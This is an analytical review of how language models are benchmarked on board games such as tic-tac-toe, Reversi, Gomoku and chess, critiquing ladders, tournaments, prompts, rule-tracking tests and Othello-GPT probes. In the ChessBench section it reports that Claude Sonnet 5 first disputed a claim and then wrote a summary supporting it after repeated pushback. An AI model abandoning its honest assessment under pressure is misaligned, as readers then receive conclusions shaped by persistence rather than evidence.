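In BotzoneBench, a model normally clears a level by scoring at least 50%. By that standard, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, narrowly, DeepSeek 3.2 matched the optimal bots, but GPT-5.2 and the three smaller Qwen models did not. Li and colleagues write that every model "matched the optimal bot, though with varying consistency", which is true only in the sense that every model drew at least one game.

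The differences between Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 could easily be chance, but Qwen3-235B's lead over them is too large for that. Games against a random opponent are again a poor measure of skill, since Qwen3-32B won all 16 of them but drew only seven of its 32 games against perfect play.

DeepSeek's even split would also result if the model always drew as one player and always lost as the other. For instance, the bots might always open in a corner, and the model might never reply in the centre. It would then have made the same mistake 16 times, and the 32 games would contain much less information than they seem to. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues report only totals for the two sides together.

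### Newer models and more reasoning

Rada and Lisý's results, from August 2026, are more recent and more detailed. Each model played 100 games against a minimax program that chose at random between equally good moves. The models used high reasoning effort where that setting was available. "Correct decisions" excludes positions where every legal move has the same value.

| Model | Correct decisions | Draws | Losses | Illegal or unreadable move |
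|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 84 | 16 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 76 | 22 | 2 |

These figures also show how many decisions matter in a game. Tic-tac-toe is a draw with perfect play, and a perfect opponent never lets a model recover from a losing move, so each loss contains exactly one value-losing move. GPT-5 mini lost 16 of 100 games and got 7.8% of its decisions wrong, so it faced about 205 decisions that mattered, or two per game. If *p* is the share of correct decisions, a model should therefore draw about *p*² of its games. That gives 85% for GPT-5 mini, which drew 84%. The rule is within two percentage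 points of the actual draw rate for every model in the table.

GPT-5.2 drew 47% of its games in BotzoneBench, so the same rule suggests that it got only about 68% of such decisions right. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, did better with low reasoning effort. The comparison is rough because the models may have faced harder problems against the bots than against Rada and Lisý's opponent, but a gap this large still needs an explanation.

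Reasoning effort is the most likely cause. Li and colleagues used each model's default settings without reporting the effort, and defaults can differ a lot between vendors. When Rada and Lisý varied the effort, it made a large difference:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 73.1% | 84.3% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.8% | 88.7% | 92.2% |

GPT-5 mini would draw 57% of its games at low effort and 85% at high effort under the *p*² rule. High effort used about five times as many tokens per move. If GPT-5.2 did little or no reasoning by default, its result would be much less surprising. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-235B-Instruct drew 31 games even though Li and colleagues deliberately excluded that model's extended-reasoning version.

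The prompt may have made the models play worse. It includes the instruction to "briefly evaluate a few promising moves", which is bad advice when seven of eight replies lose and the refutation takes five plies. It also describes the goal as winning or drawing by forming three in a row, although a draw in tic-tac-toe means that neither player has done so. Every model got this prompt, so the prompt alone cannot explain the differences between them, but a model that reasons at length before answering may have been less affected by the instruction to be brief. Running GPT-5.2 at several effort levels with two versions of the prompt would help separate these explanations and cost very little.

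Older models made simpler mistakes. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which Gemini-2.0-Flash missed an immediate win and GPT-4o won on the next turn.

Rada and Lisý also used tic-tac-toe to test whether a model can learn from its own games. After each game, GPT-5 nano reviewed its moves one by one, and from time to time it turned these reviews into a short list of general rules. It consulted the rules and similar past positions in later games. With medium reasoning effort, this raised its draw rate to 86.8%, compared with 81.8% for a system that remembered past positions but labelled each move only with the final result of its game. Because a draw is the best possible result, the remaining 13.2% is the model's exact shortfall, which nobody could have measured in an unsolved game.

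### A pass may be memory

Tic-tac-toe strategy is all over the web, so a model can take the centre without looking ahead at all. Rada and Lisý therefore disguised the game. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game, because the numbers can be arranged in a grid so that the winning triples are its rows, columns and diagonals:

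```
2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8
```

In a second version, every number is 5 higher and the target is 30. In a third, players try to cross a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps. These are the shares of correct decisions:

| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 70.3% |
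| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 100% | 98.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 88.8% | 78.5% | 84.4% |

Rada and Lisý conclude that the disguises made little difference, which is fair for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, but two of the smaller models lost more than 20 points on the river version. The best evidence against pure memory comes from the version with a target of 30, where Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mentioned tic-tac-toe in only 26% of the summaries of its reasoning but still made 99.1% of its decisions correctly.

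However, a model may recognise a game without naming it, and can then convert the numbers into a grid and use what it remembers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only perfect player, named tic-tac-toe in at least 83% of its summaries for each disguise. Its score shows that it can translate unfamiliar rules accurately, but not that it worked out the moves from scratch.

A perfect opponent can also make a model look more reliable than it is, because perfect play tends to lead to well-known positions. GPT-OSS 120B produced an illegal or unreadable move in 8 of 100 games against the perfect player, but in 23 of 100 against a program that sometimes made mistakes. Rada and Lisý suggest that the second program led the model into positions it had seen less often. A test should therefore include some unusual positions as well as full games.

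### Positions that a weak solution leaves out

A strong solution lets a tester mark any move in any position, while a weak solution covers only the positions its strategy needs. Takizawa's Reversi program, for example, always gets at least a draw but doesn't necessarily punish a blunder. If a model makes a losing move and the program replies with a safe move that leads back to a draw, the result doesn't show the model's mistake.

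In the 2024 paper, Takizawa proposed a compromise called a semi-strong solution. It gives the exact value of every position that can arise when one player follows a fixed perfect strategy and the other plays any legal moves. A tester needs these values for games between a model and a perfect program, because the model may make any number of mistakes. Takizawa has published such a solution for 6×6 Reversi. It stores about 97 million positions, and the search that produced it covered 43 billion, about 32 times as many as a weak solution needed. 6×6 Reversi would also be useful for testing language models because their training data probably contains much less about it than about the full game.

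Reversi on the full 8×8 board has no semi-strong solution, but an engine such as Edax can still grade the later moves of a game exactly, whether or not the proof covers them.

Gomoku is harder to check because Allis's proof covers every White reply, but only to the Black moves that Allis and the program chose. If a model playing Black departs from those moves on its second stone, the proof doesn't show whether Black is still winning. A threat-space search can often confirm a win, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out.

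### A failure does not explain itself

Perfect play in a small game also doesn't guarantee good play in a larger one. Gemini 3.1 Pro played tic-tac-toe and Nim perfectly against Rada and Lisý's optimal opponents, but in Connect Four it lost all ten games against a program that estimates its chances from random trial games. It moved first in five of them, so it started those games from a won position. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 also lost all ten games, although all three models had beaten a random mover every time.

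The three models averaged about ten moves per game before losing, while perfect play would last at least 20 moves for each side. Rada and Lisý conclude that the models already fail in the opening. But the length of a game doesn't show when it became lost. A model could throw away the win with its first disc and still hold out for a long time, or play well for nine moves and then miss a simple threat. Connect Four is strongly solved and the tables are public, so someone could look up every position from these 30 games and find the moves that lost them.

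Even then, the tables would not show why the model chose those moves. If a model playing O answers a corner opening in tic-tac-toe with b1, it may have misread the grid, stopped calculating too early, or misremembered a rule about where to play. The tables would show the same drop in value, from a draw to a loss, in each case.

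## How do models compare across the four games?

The tests described so far used different models, opponents and prompts, so it is hard to tell which games a model plays best or whether skill in one carries over to another. BotzoneBench seems to be the only benchmark that puts the same models through Gomoku, Ataxx, Reversi and chess. Li and colleagues tested eight models on these four games and tic-tac-toe. Five were flagship models at the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek 3.2 and Qwen3-235B), and three were smaller versions of Qwen3. Nobody seems to have published BotzoneBench results for newer models since the paper came out in February 2026.

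### Climbing a ladder of bots

The opponents come from Botzone, a website where people upload game-playing programs (bots) that compete for rank. Universities use it for teaching, and it hosts about 213,000 bots. Li and colleagues built a ladder of opponents for each game. Level 0 is a bot that moves at random, and each higher level has one to four bots of similar strength. Where possible, they mixed bots based on hand-written rules, search and machine learning. The bots stay fixed, so a model tested next year would face the same opponents as one tested today.

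A model climbs the ladder like this:

1. It plays 16 games against the random bot.
2. If it wins at least 50% of the games that had a winner, it moves up a level. Draws don't count, so the win rate is wins / (wins + losses).
3. At each later level it plays 32 games, half of them as first player. Where a level has four bots, that presumably means only eight games against each.
4. It stops at the first level where it wins less than 50%. Its result is that level plus its "progress", which is twice its win rate there.

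In Gomoku, for example, GPT-5.2 cleared levels 0 to 2 and then won 14 of 32 games (43.75%) at level 3, so its result is level 3 with 87.5% progress. The paper's main results table labels the progress figures as win rates, so a reader could easily conclude that GPT-5.2 won 87.5% of its level 3 games, which would have been enough to advance.

The appendix gives the actual counts. These are each model's wins, draws and losses at the level where it stopped:

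| Model | Gomoku | Ataxx | Reversi | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Level 5: 4–0–28 | Level 5: 11–0–21 | Level 4: 12–0–20 | Level 1: 0–0–32 |
| GPT-5.2 | Level 3: 14–0–18 | Level 3: 15–0–17 | Level 1: 11–2–19 | Level 2: 0–0–32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Level 3: 10–0–22 | Level 3: 12–0–20 | Level 2: 7–2–23 | Level 1: 0–0–32 |
| Qwen3-235B | Level 3: 12–0–20 | Level 3: 7–0–24 | Level 2: 3–0–29 | Level 1: 0–0–32 |
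| DeepSeek 3.2 | Level 3: 5–0–27 | Level 3: 10–0–21 | Level 2: 3–1–28 | Level 1: 0–0–32 |
| Qwen3-32B | Level 3: 7–0–25 | Level 3: 9–0–23 | Level 1: 5–0–26 | Level 1: 0–0–32 |
| Qwen3-14B | Level 2: 12–0–19 | Level 1: 13–0–19 | Level 1: 3–1–28 | Level 0: 1–12–2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Level 2: 5–0–23 | Level 0: 7–0–9 | Level 0: 5–0–11 | Level 0: 2–9–5 |

Some rows add up to fewer than 16 or 32 games because Li and colleagues discarded games that failed twice for technical reasons. The appendix table for level 3 mistakenly includes the Gomoku column twice and leaves out Reversi. Only Gemini 3 Pro reached level 3 in Reversi, so only its score is missing. That score must have been at least 50%, because Gemini went on to level 4.

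Gemini 3 Pro was clearly the best of the eight in Gomoku, Ataxx and Reversi. The ranking of the other models varied by game. GPT-5.2 came second in Gomoku and Ataxx, but in Reversi it was the only flagship model that failed to clear level 1.

That difference could be partly luck, since a win rate based on 32 games has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. A model that would win 40% of its games in the long run has about a one-in-six chance of being promoted. DeepSeek 3.2 cleared level 1 in Reversi with 15 wins, 15 losses and a draw. If it had lost one of the games it won, it would have stopped at the same level as GPT-5.2.

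Within the Qwen3 family, bigger models generally got further. In Ataxx, the 32-billion-parameter model did clearly better than the 14-billion one, but the 235-billion version did no better than the 32-billion one.

### A level means something different in each game

Li and colleagues warn that levels can be compared only within a game. The table below shows why, giving the average share of ranked Botzone bots that the bots at each level outrank and the number of ranked bots that these shares imply.

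| Level | Gomoku | Ataxx | Reversi | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 7% | 18% | 57% |
| 2 | 16% | 8% | 25% | 71% |
| 3 | 23% | 9% | 34% | 86% |
| 4 | 37% | 16% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 72% | 33% | 63% | – |
| 6 | 96% | 42% | 82% | – |
| Ranked bots | 553 | 1,107 | 727 | 7 |

(The shares count the bot itself, which is how the best chess bot gets 100%.)

The gaps between levels vary widely. The first three levels of Ataxx are less than three percentage points apart, while the gap between levels 4 and 5 in Gomoku is 35 points. A model could beat every level of Ataxx without playing a bot from the top half of the ranking.

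Gemini 3 Pro stalled at level 5 in Gomoku and Ataxx and at level 4 in Reversi, so Reversi was its weakest game of the three by level. The bots that stopped it outrank 72% of their field in Gomoku, 50% in Reversi and 33% in Ataxx. By that measure, Gomoku was its strongest game and Ataxx its weakest.

The levels that Gemini cleared give the same order, with 37% in Gomoku, 34% in Reversi and 16% in Ataxx. In the four games here, the bots that Gemini matched rank below the middle, which doesn't fit well with the claim by Li and colleagues that the best models are comparable to mid-to-high-tier game programs in several games. The claim may be more accurate for the card games.

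Percentages still can't be compared directly across games, because each one depends on who uploaded bots for that game. The 1,107 ranked Ataxx bots might include hundreds of half-finished student exercises, or they might be stronger on the whole than the Gomoku bots. A bot that outranks a third of the Ataxx bots could be closer to perfect play than one that outranks most of the Gomoku bots.

A bot's rank is also only a rough guide to how hard it is for a language model to beat. Five models reached level 3 in Ataxx and went no further. Together they won about two-thirds of their games at level 1, 70% at level 2 and 34% at level 3. Yet the bots' scores on the site rise by similar amounts, about 70 points from level 1 to level 2 and 60 from level 2 to level 3. If those scores work like Elo ratings, the win rate should have dropped from 70% to about 62%. The bots earned their scores against other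 bots, and the level 3 bots were much harder for language models than expected from those scores. They may be the first on the ladder to look a few plies ahead, but the published figures don't show whether they are.

### What the chess ladder hides

Four of the five flagship models won all 16 games against the random chess bot, and GPT-5.2 won 15 and drew one. At level 1, GPT-5.2 was the only one of the five that did not lose every game.

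In chess, the first real opponent was the level 1 bot, the fourth-best of seven ranked bots. A model that can barely beat random moves and a model that just misses drawing with the level 1 bot would both score 0 out of 32. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the chess bots are too far apart in strength. The three ranked bots below level 1 might have filled some of the gap.

Google's Kaggle Game Arena shows how much the gap conceals. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, had eleven models play chess against one another, with 40 games per pair and colours split evenly. They set the weakest model's rating to 0. Four of the models also took part in BotzoneBench:

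| Model | BotzoneBench, level 1 | Game Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0–0–32 | 1325 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3–28–1 | 933 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0–0–32 | 189 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0–0–32 | 0 |

Three models with identical scores in BotzoneBench are more than 1,300 rating points apart in Game Arena. Li and colleagues rank GPT-5.2 first in chess in BotzoneBench, but Gemini 3 Pro leads it by 392 rating points in Game Arena and should score about 90% against it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues got a similar result when they started the games from 20 popular openings, so Gemini's lead doesn't depend on a single opening.

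In BotzoneBench, GPT-5.2 drew 28 of its 32 games at level 1. The promotion rule ignores draws, so its three wins and one loss gave it a win rate of 75%. (Under the same rule, one win and 31 draws would count as 100%.) GPT-5.2 would also have passed if draws had counted as half a win, with 17 points out of 32. Strangely, it then lost all 32 games at level 2, although the level 2 bot's score is only 119 points higher, which on an Elo scale would predict a result of about 36%.

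The scores may not be very reliable, since the ranking includes only seven bots. Alternatively, the level 1 bot may be prone to draws. The chess prompt shows only the current position, not the earlier moves, so a model cannot detect that it is repeating a position. That could explain many draws, but not why Gemini 3 Pro lost to the level 1 bot every time.

The way the prompt describes the board is a likelier reason for Gemini's result. Game Arena uses the standard FEN notation and adds the moves played so far. BotzoneBench uses its own four-character codes, which models are very unlikely to have seen in training. Replaying level 1 with FEN would be an easy way to test this explanation.

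### Four games, four kinds of prompt

The prompts differ between the games as well, which is another reason to be careful when comparing results.

| Game | Strategy advice | Legal moves listed | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | Yes | No, only the occupied cells | Grid of X, O and dots |
| Ataxx | No | Yes | Grid of symbols |
| Reversi | No | Yes | Grid of symbols |
| Chess | No | Yes | Grid of codes such as PWF1 |

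Li and colleagues say they list the valid moves in every position, but the Gomoku prompt doesn't list them. It is also the only one of the four prompts that includes strategy hints. The others have no advice such as taking corners in Reversi or protecting the king in chess. Against the random bot, the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, won 14 of 16 Gomoku games but lost most of its Ataxx and Reversi games. Gomoku may be easier to play passably, but the hints probably helped too.

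In Gomoku, the model has to check its chosen cell against a list of occupied cells, while in the other games it can copy a move from a list of legal moves. The list of legal moves helps most in chess, where a move can be illegal for reasons that are easy to miss, such as leaving the king in check. In Reversi, the model can use the list to see where it can play, but it still has to work out which discs each move would flip.

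The Reversi prompt also seems to contradict itself. The instructions use letters for columns and numbers for rows, but the example board has numbers across the top and letters down the side. A model that followed the instructions would look at the wrong squares. This may be one reason the flagship models other than Gemini 3 Pro lost 20 of their 64 Reversi games against a bot that moves at random, but only two of 64 in Ataxx. Taking as many discs as possible would also produce poor results. Gemini won all 16 of its games, so the prompt did not make the game unplayable.

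The chess prompt has a similar problem. Its example of the starting position gives every piece shown the mark that the prompt's key defines as "has moved before". This would rule out castling, a combined move of king and rook that is legal only if neither has moved.

### Models against one another

*Who is a Better Player*, by Zhou and colleagues, ran tournaments in 2025 in which 20 models played each other rather than fixed opponents. They played Gomoku, Reversi, chess, tic-tac-toe and a game whose rules the two players negotiated. Each pair played each game three times, so one model moved first more often than the other. This matters in Gomoku, where the first player has a large advantage. BotzoneBench avoids the problem by having the model play each side equally often.

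The chess tournaments barely separated the models because so many games were drawn. Gemini-2.0-Flash, which had the best average rating over the five games, drew 17 of its 19 chess games in a typical tournament, while DeepSeek-V3 drew 14 and won the other five. Chess games averaged about 152 plies. Zhou and colleagues attribute the draws to repeated positions and conclude that the models struggle to turn an advantage into a win. This is consistent with other chess tests, in which weak models drew many games against random opponents.

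Zhou and colleagues found nearly as many cycles of wins (such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A) in Reversi (79) as in Gomoku (93), but only 8 in chess. They take the cycles as a sign that models have distinct strengths against particular opponents, but luck also produces cycles. If 20 players decided every match by tossing a coin, there would be about 285 cycles of three players alone, since each group of three has a one-in-four chance of forming one. Chess has few cycles mainly because a draw doesn't count as a win for either player, so the low number doesn't mean that the chess ranking is more stable.

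One of the Reversi games shows how hard it is to judge play from the score. Zhou and colleagues describe it as an upset in which Grok-3 was at a significant disadvantage for 55 moves and then overtook a stronger opponent. The disadvantage was probably in discs, but the disc count is a poor guide to who is winning until the last few moves, so Grok-3 may have been ahead for much of the game rather than coming from behind. An engine could have calculated the true value of the last 20 or so positions and shown whether and when the lead changed.

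It is also unclear why Grok-3 was the underdog. The paper names Grok-3's opponent as Qwen2.5-VL, which isn't on the list of players. The two Qwen models on the list have Reversi ratings of 1466 and 1481, both lower than Grok-3's 1524.

### Fixed opponents or a tournament?

Li and colleagues argue against tournaments between models because the number of matches grows with the square of the number of models, the ratings depend on which models take part, and tournaments provide no fixed standard for measuring progress over the years.

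A full round robin would be expensive. With 39 models there are 741 pairs, so at 40 matches per pair, each game would require 29,640 matches. A ladder of six levels needs at most 208 matches per model, or 8,112 for all 39. Each ladder match also costs less, because only one of the two players is a language model.

But a tournament doesn't have to play every match. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe how Game Arena now decides which matches are worth playing. The system regularly estimates how confident it can be about which of two models is stronger. Up to 95% confidence, the pair keeps its full quota of games. Above that, the system multiplies the quota by

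1 − (20(*q* − 0.95))³

where *q* is the confidence. At 98% the pair keeps 78% of its quota, at 99% it keeps 49%, and at 100% it gets no more games. Models within 40 rating points of each other therefore play nearly all their scheduled games, while pairs at least 500 points apart play about 16% of them.

Ranking 39 models in chess took 8,838 matches, close to the upper limit for a ladder. Plomecka and colleagues also tested the method on an earlier chess tournament, a full round robin of 6,120 games among 18 models. It reproduced the ranking almost exactly with 1,462 of those games.

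A more serious problem is that the ratings have no fixed standard. GPT-5.2's chess rating in the Game Arena results was 933 in September 2026 and 831 in November, although it was presumably the same model. The weakest player is rated zero, and that was DeepSeek 3.2 in September but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November. Even the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed, from 744 points to 831.

Plomecka and colleagues keep the scale of their overall ten-game ranking steady by fixing the average rating of 15 older models. This works as long as enough old models remain available to play new ones. Game Arena retired six models in early October 2026 alone, whereas a bot can stay available as long as somebody keeps its code.

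Anchor bots measure a model well only when it is close to their own strength, whereas a tournament with many models usually includes some of similar strength to any newcomer. The chess ladder would have needed several more bots to separate models that Game Arena separated easily. Once a model beats the best bot on a ladder, the ladder also provides no further information about how good the model is.

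The two methods can agree when the ladder has enough levels. Li and colleagues ran a small Reversi tournament among four of their models, with four games per pair. Gemini 3 Pro won 11 of its 12 games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won seven, DeepSeek 3.2 won four and Qwen3-235B won two, the same order as on the ladder. (These totals treat the second number in each cell of the published table as losses. The caption defines it as wins as second player, but that would make the table inconsistent.) The results don't include GPT-5.2 because the connection to it was unstable.

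A benchmark can also combine games against fixed programs with games between models. The *MicroRTS LLM Competition* (2026), in which models play a real-time strategy game, bases its scores on games against six fixed programs and lists games between models only as a supplement. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instead base their chess ratings on games between models, then match the models against several strengths of Stockfish to estimate where they stand on an engine scale. They note that the estimate is less reliable for models whose strength falls outside the range of those opponents.

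### What newer models add

The most recent large comparison covers ten games, but chess is the only one of the four it includes. In the November results from Plomecka and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon leads in chess with 1648 points, 817 more than GPT-5.2 and 433 more than Gemini 3 Flash, which had been almost level with Gemini 3 Pro in September. Models have clearly improved at chess since BotzoneBench, and they would probably also place higher on its ladders for other games, but nobody has measured that.

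The suite does include other board games without luck or hidden information, so it can show whether newer models are good at several such games at once. These are some of the models' places among the 39 in chess, in checkers and in dots and boxes, where players draw lines between dots and score by completing squares:

| Model | Chess | Checkers | Dots and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 |
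| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 24 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 27 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26 | 6 | 6 |

Across all 39 models, the rank correlation between chess and checkers is about 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order in both. This is a much closer link than Zhou and colleagues found between Gomoku and Reversi in 2025. One reason may be that these models differ more in general ability, from small, cheap ones to the best available. They also played many more games, so luck affects the rankings less.

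Below the top few places, though, a model's rank in one game is a poor predictor of its rank in another. Claude Opus 5 is among the best at checkers and dots and boxes but in the bottom half at chess, and the reverse is true of GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference can't be explained simply by chess requiring more planning, because then the models that do well at chess should also do well at the other two.

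## Is a lost game a failure to plan or a failure to read the board?

A rating shows how often a model loses, but not why. A language model can lose in four ways, and only the last can be a failure to plan. The Reversi position with three empty squares illustrates all four. White wins by playing e8 but loses by playing b2, because Black then takes the corner a1 and flips five discs along the diagonal.

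| What goes wrong | Example with White to move |
|---|---|
| The answer breaks the required format | "The gap on the bottom edge" instead of e8 |
| The move is illegal | a1, which would enclose nothing |
| The model misjudges what a move changes | b2, expecting Black's reply on a1 to flip only one disc |
| The model has the board right but chooses badly | b2, without considering Black's reply |

The last two mistakes produce the same move, so the game record can't show which one occurred. A language model can easily misjudge the reply because the prompt still shows the board as it was before b2. On that board c3 is black, so a1 seems to flip only the disc on b2. Even when the model has the right board in mind, a bad choice doesn't always mean it failed to look ahead. It may have considered the reply and then misjudged the resulting position.

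### Applying the rules in 35 games

Researchers can test board reading separately by asking a model about positions without asking for a good move. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk did this in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (February 2026). They gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal logic language, in which a position is a list of facts such as which piece stands on which square. A program that applies the rules exactly then checked the answers. The games include chess, Connect Four and two versions of Reversi, but not Gomoku or Ataxx.

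The Jaccard score is the number of facts that appear in both the model's answer and the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either. The exact-match score is the share of answers with no mistakes. If a position has one fact for each of 64 squares, an answer with one wrong square shares 63 facts with the correct one, out of 65 that appear in either, so its Jaccard score is 0.97. A model that copied the old board without making the chess move would still score about 0.94, so a high Jaccard score doesn't mean much on its own.

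These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four models, with the Jaccard score first:

| Task | Connect Four | Reversi, version 1 | Reversi, version 2 | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply one move to a given position | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% | 0.998, 85% |
| List all legal moves | 1.00, 100% | 0.86, 25% | 0.85, 45% | 0.78, 15% |
| Apply 5 moves from the start | 1.00, 100% | 0.75, 65% | 0.91, 75% | 0.99, 65% |
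| Apply 10 moves from the start | 0.85, 85% | 0.80, 65% | 0.89, 50% | 0.98, 25% |
| Choose 5 legal moves and give the result | 1.00, 100% | 0.73, 40% | 0.72, 35% | 0.92, 10% |

The exact-match scores are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 tests per cell and a margin of error of up to 22 points.

When told which Reversi move to apply, Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped the right discs every time, but it usually failed to list all the legal moves. One omission makes the whole answer wrong, so if a position has ten legal moves and a model finds each one 90% of the time, it gives a complete list only 35% of the time. A player needs just one good legal move, so these scores exaggerate how often a model would make an illegal move in a game. The best model also varied by game. GPT-OSS 120B listed all the Reversi moves 55% and 85% of the time in the two versions, well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but never listed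 all the legal moves in chess.

Comparing the number of perfect answers with the average Jaccard score helps separate formatting mistakes from misread boards. After ten moves of Connect Four, 17 of 20 answers were perfect and the average was 0.85, so the other three must have scored zero. A readable answer would almost certainly have got at least one square right. Świechowski and colleagues give zero to any answer the checking program can't read, so those three were probably formatting mistakes. In chess, the 15 imperfect answers after ten moves averaged about 0.97, or roughly one wrong square each, which looks like a real failure to track the board.

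The clearest formatting problem was in a game called Battlebrushes. After five moves, only 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were accepted, compared with 100% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. Świechowski and colleagues found that Pro had repeatedly misplaced brackets, although it got all the facts right.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was also given the five-move task with the names in the rules disguised. When random strings replaced the names, it scored 70% and 65% on the two versions of Reversi, about the same as before. When unrelated words replaced them, so that "cell" became "openvessel", it scored 0% and 5%. Misleading names evidently disrupted its tracking much more than meaningless ones.

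### Do illegal moves mean that a model has lost the board?

*ChessBench* (2026), a document on a York University web server, argues that they do, and that models play chess badly as a result. It uses ratings from the website ChessBench, which is separate from the ChessBench LLM leaderboard. The document's byline is "Claude.ai", and it isn't a conventional university study. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), a blog post on the same server, says that Claude Sonnet 5 first disputed the claim, then wrote the summary after repeated pushback. The argument should still be tested on its merits.

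The main measure, coherence, is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games with no illegal moves. The share of games with an illegal move is therefore at most 1 minus coherence.

| Model | Coherence | Games with an illegal move | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | At most 8.5% | 1029 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | At most 11% | 1119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | At most 19% | 1149 |

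Illegal moves don't appear to be the main reason for weak play, because among these three models, ratings fall as coherence rises. Illegal moves also account for too few losses to explain the low ratings. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro forfeits 19% of its games and scores 50% overall against opponents of its own strength. If it stopped making illegal moves and did as well in those games as in the rest, it would score about 62%, which would raise its rating by roughly 80 points. Winning all the games it now forfeits would instead add about 140. In the document, grandmasters are rated 2500 or above, at least 1,350 points higher than Gemini.

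The document's strongest evidence is that a list of legal moves raised Claude Opus's share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. The list helped a great deal, but this doesn't show that Opus had lost track of the board, because a player that picked blindly from the list would make only legal moves. A model can also know where every piece stands and still break a rule, for example by castling through an attacked square. Even with the list, 27% of Opus's moves were illegal, so some of its failures must have another cause, such as ignoring the list or writing the move incorrectly. The document acknowledges that the result might reflect trouble working out legal moves rather than losing track of the board.

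The York document nevertheless concludes that the models' architecture is the problem. Pricope (2026), in *RetroChessBench*, points out that even if an external record of the board improved a model's play, this alone would not show that the architecture was at fault. The York document's ratings are also out of date. Pricope reports that on October 27, 2026, ChessBench rated GPT-6 Astra at 1745 with its highest reasoning effort, nearly 600 points above the best model in the York document.

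### Othello-GPT

Looking inside a network is a more direct way to check whether it tracks the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT network from scratch on lists of Reversi moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The training data included no boards or rules, and didn't specify that c4 is next to b4.

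They trained one version, called Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. On games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check that it had not simply memorised games, they trained another network after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves. That network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

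They then trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's internal activity after a move and predict whether each square is black, white or empty. A linear probe can only add up weighted signals, while a nonlinear one can do some computation of its own. These are the lowest error rates across the network's eight layers:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on human games | Trained on random games |
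|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. So Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the network's activity until the probe classified one chosen disc as the other colour, then let the network finish its prediction. Measured against the altered board, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce (0.06 errors against 2.59), which is good evidence that the network uses its encoded board to find legal moves.

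*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a nonlinear probe might work out the board itself rather than read it from the network. Nanda and colleagues largely answered this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) by showing that a linear probe also works if it looks for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so the network's code for black reverses every ply, which a simple weighted sum can't undo. The researchers also changed the network's predicted moves with simple arithmetic on its activity.

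A high probe score can be misleading because most squares are easy to predict. A program that recorded who placed each disc and ignored every flip would already get much of the board right. In *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), the linear probe scored 0.99, closing 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the network must be tracking flips as well as placements.

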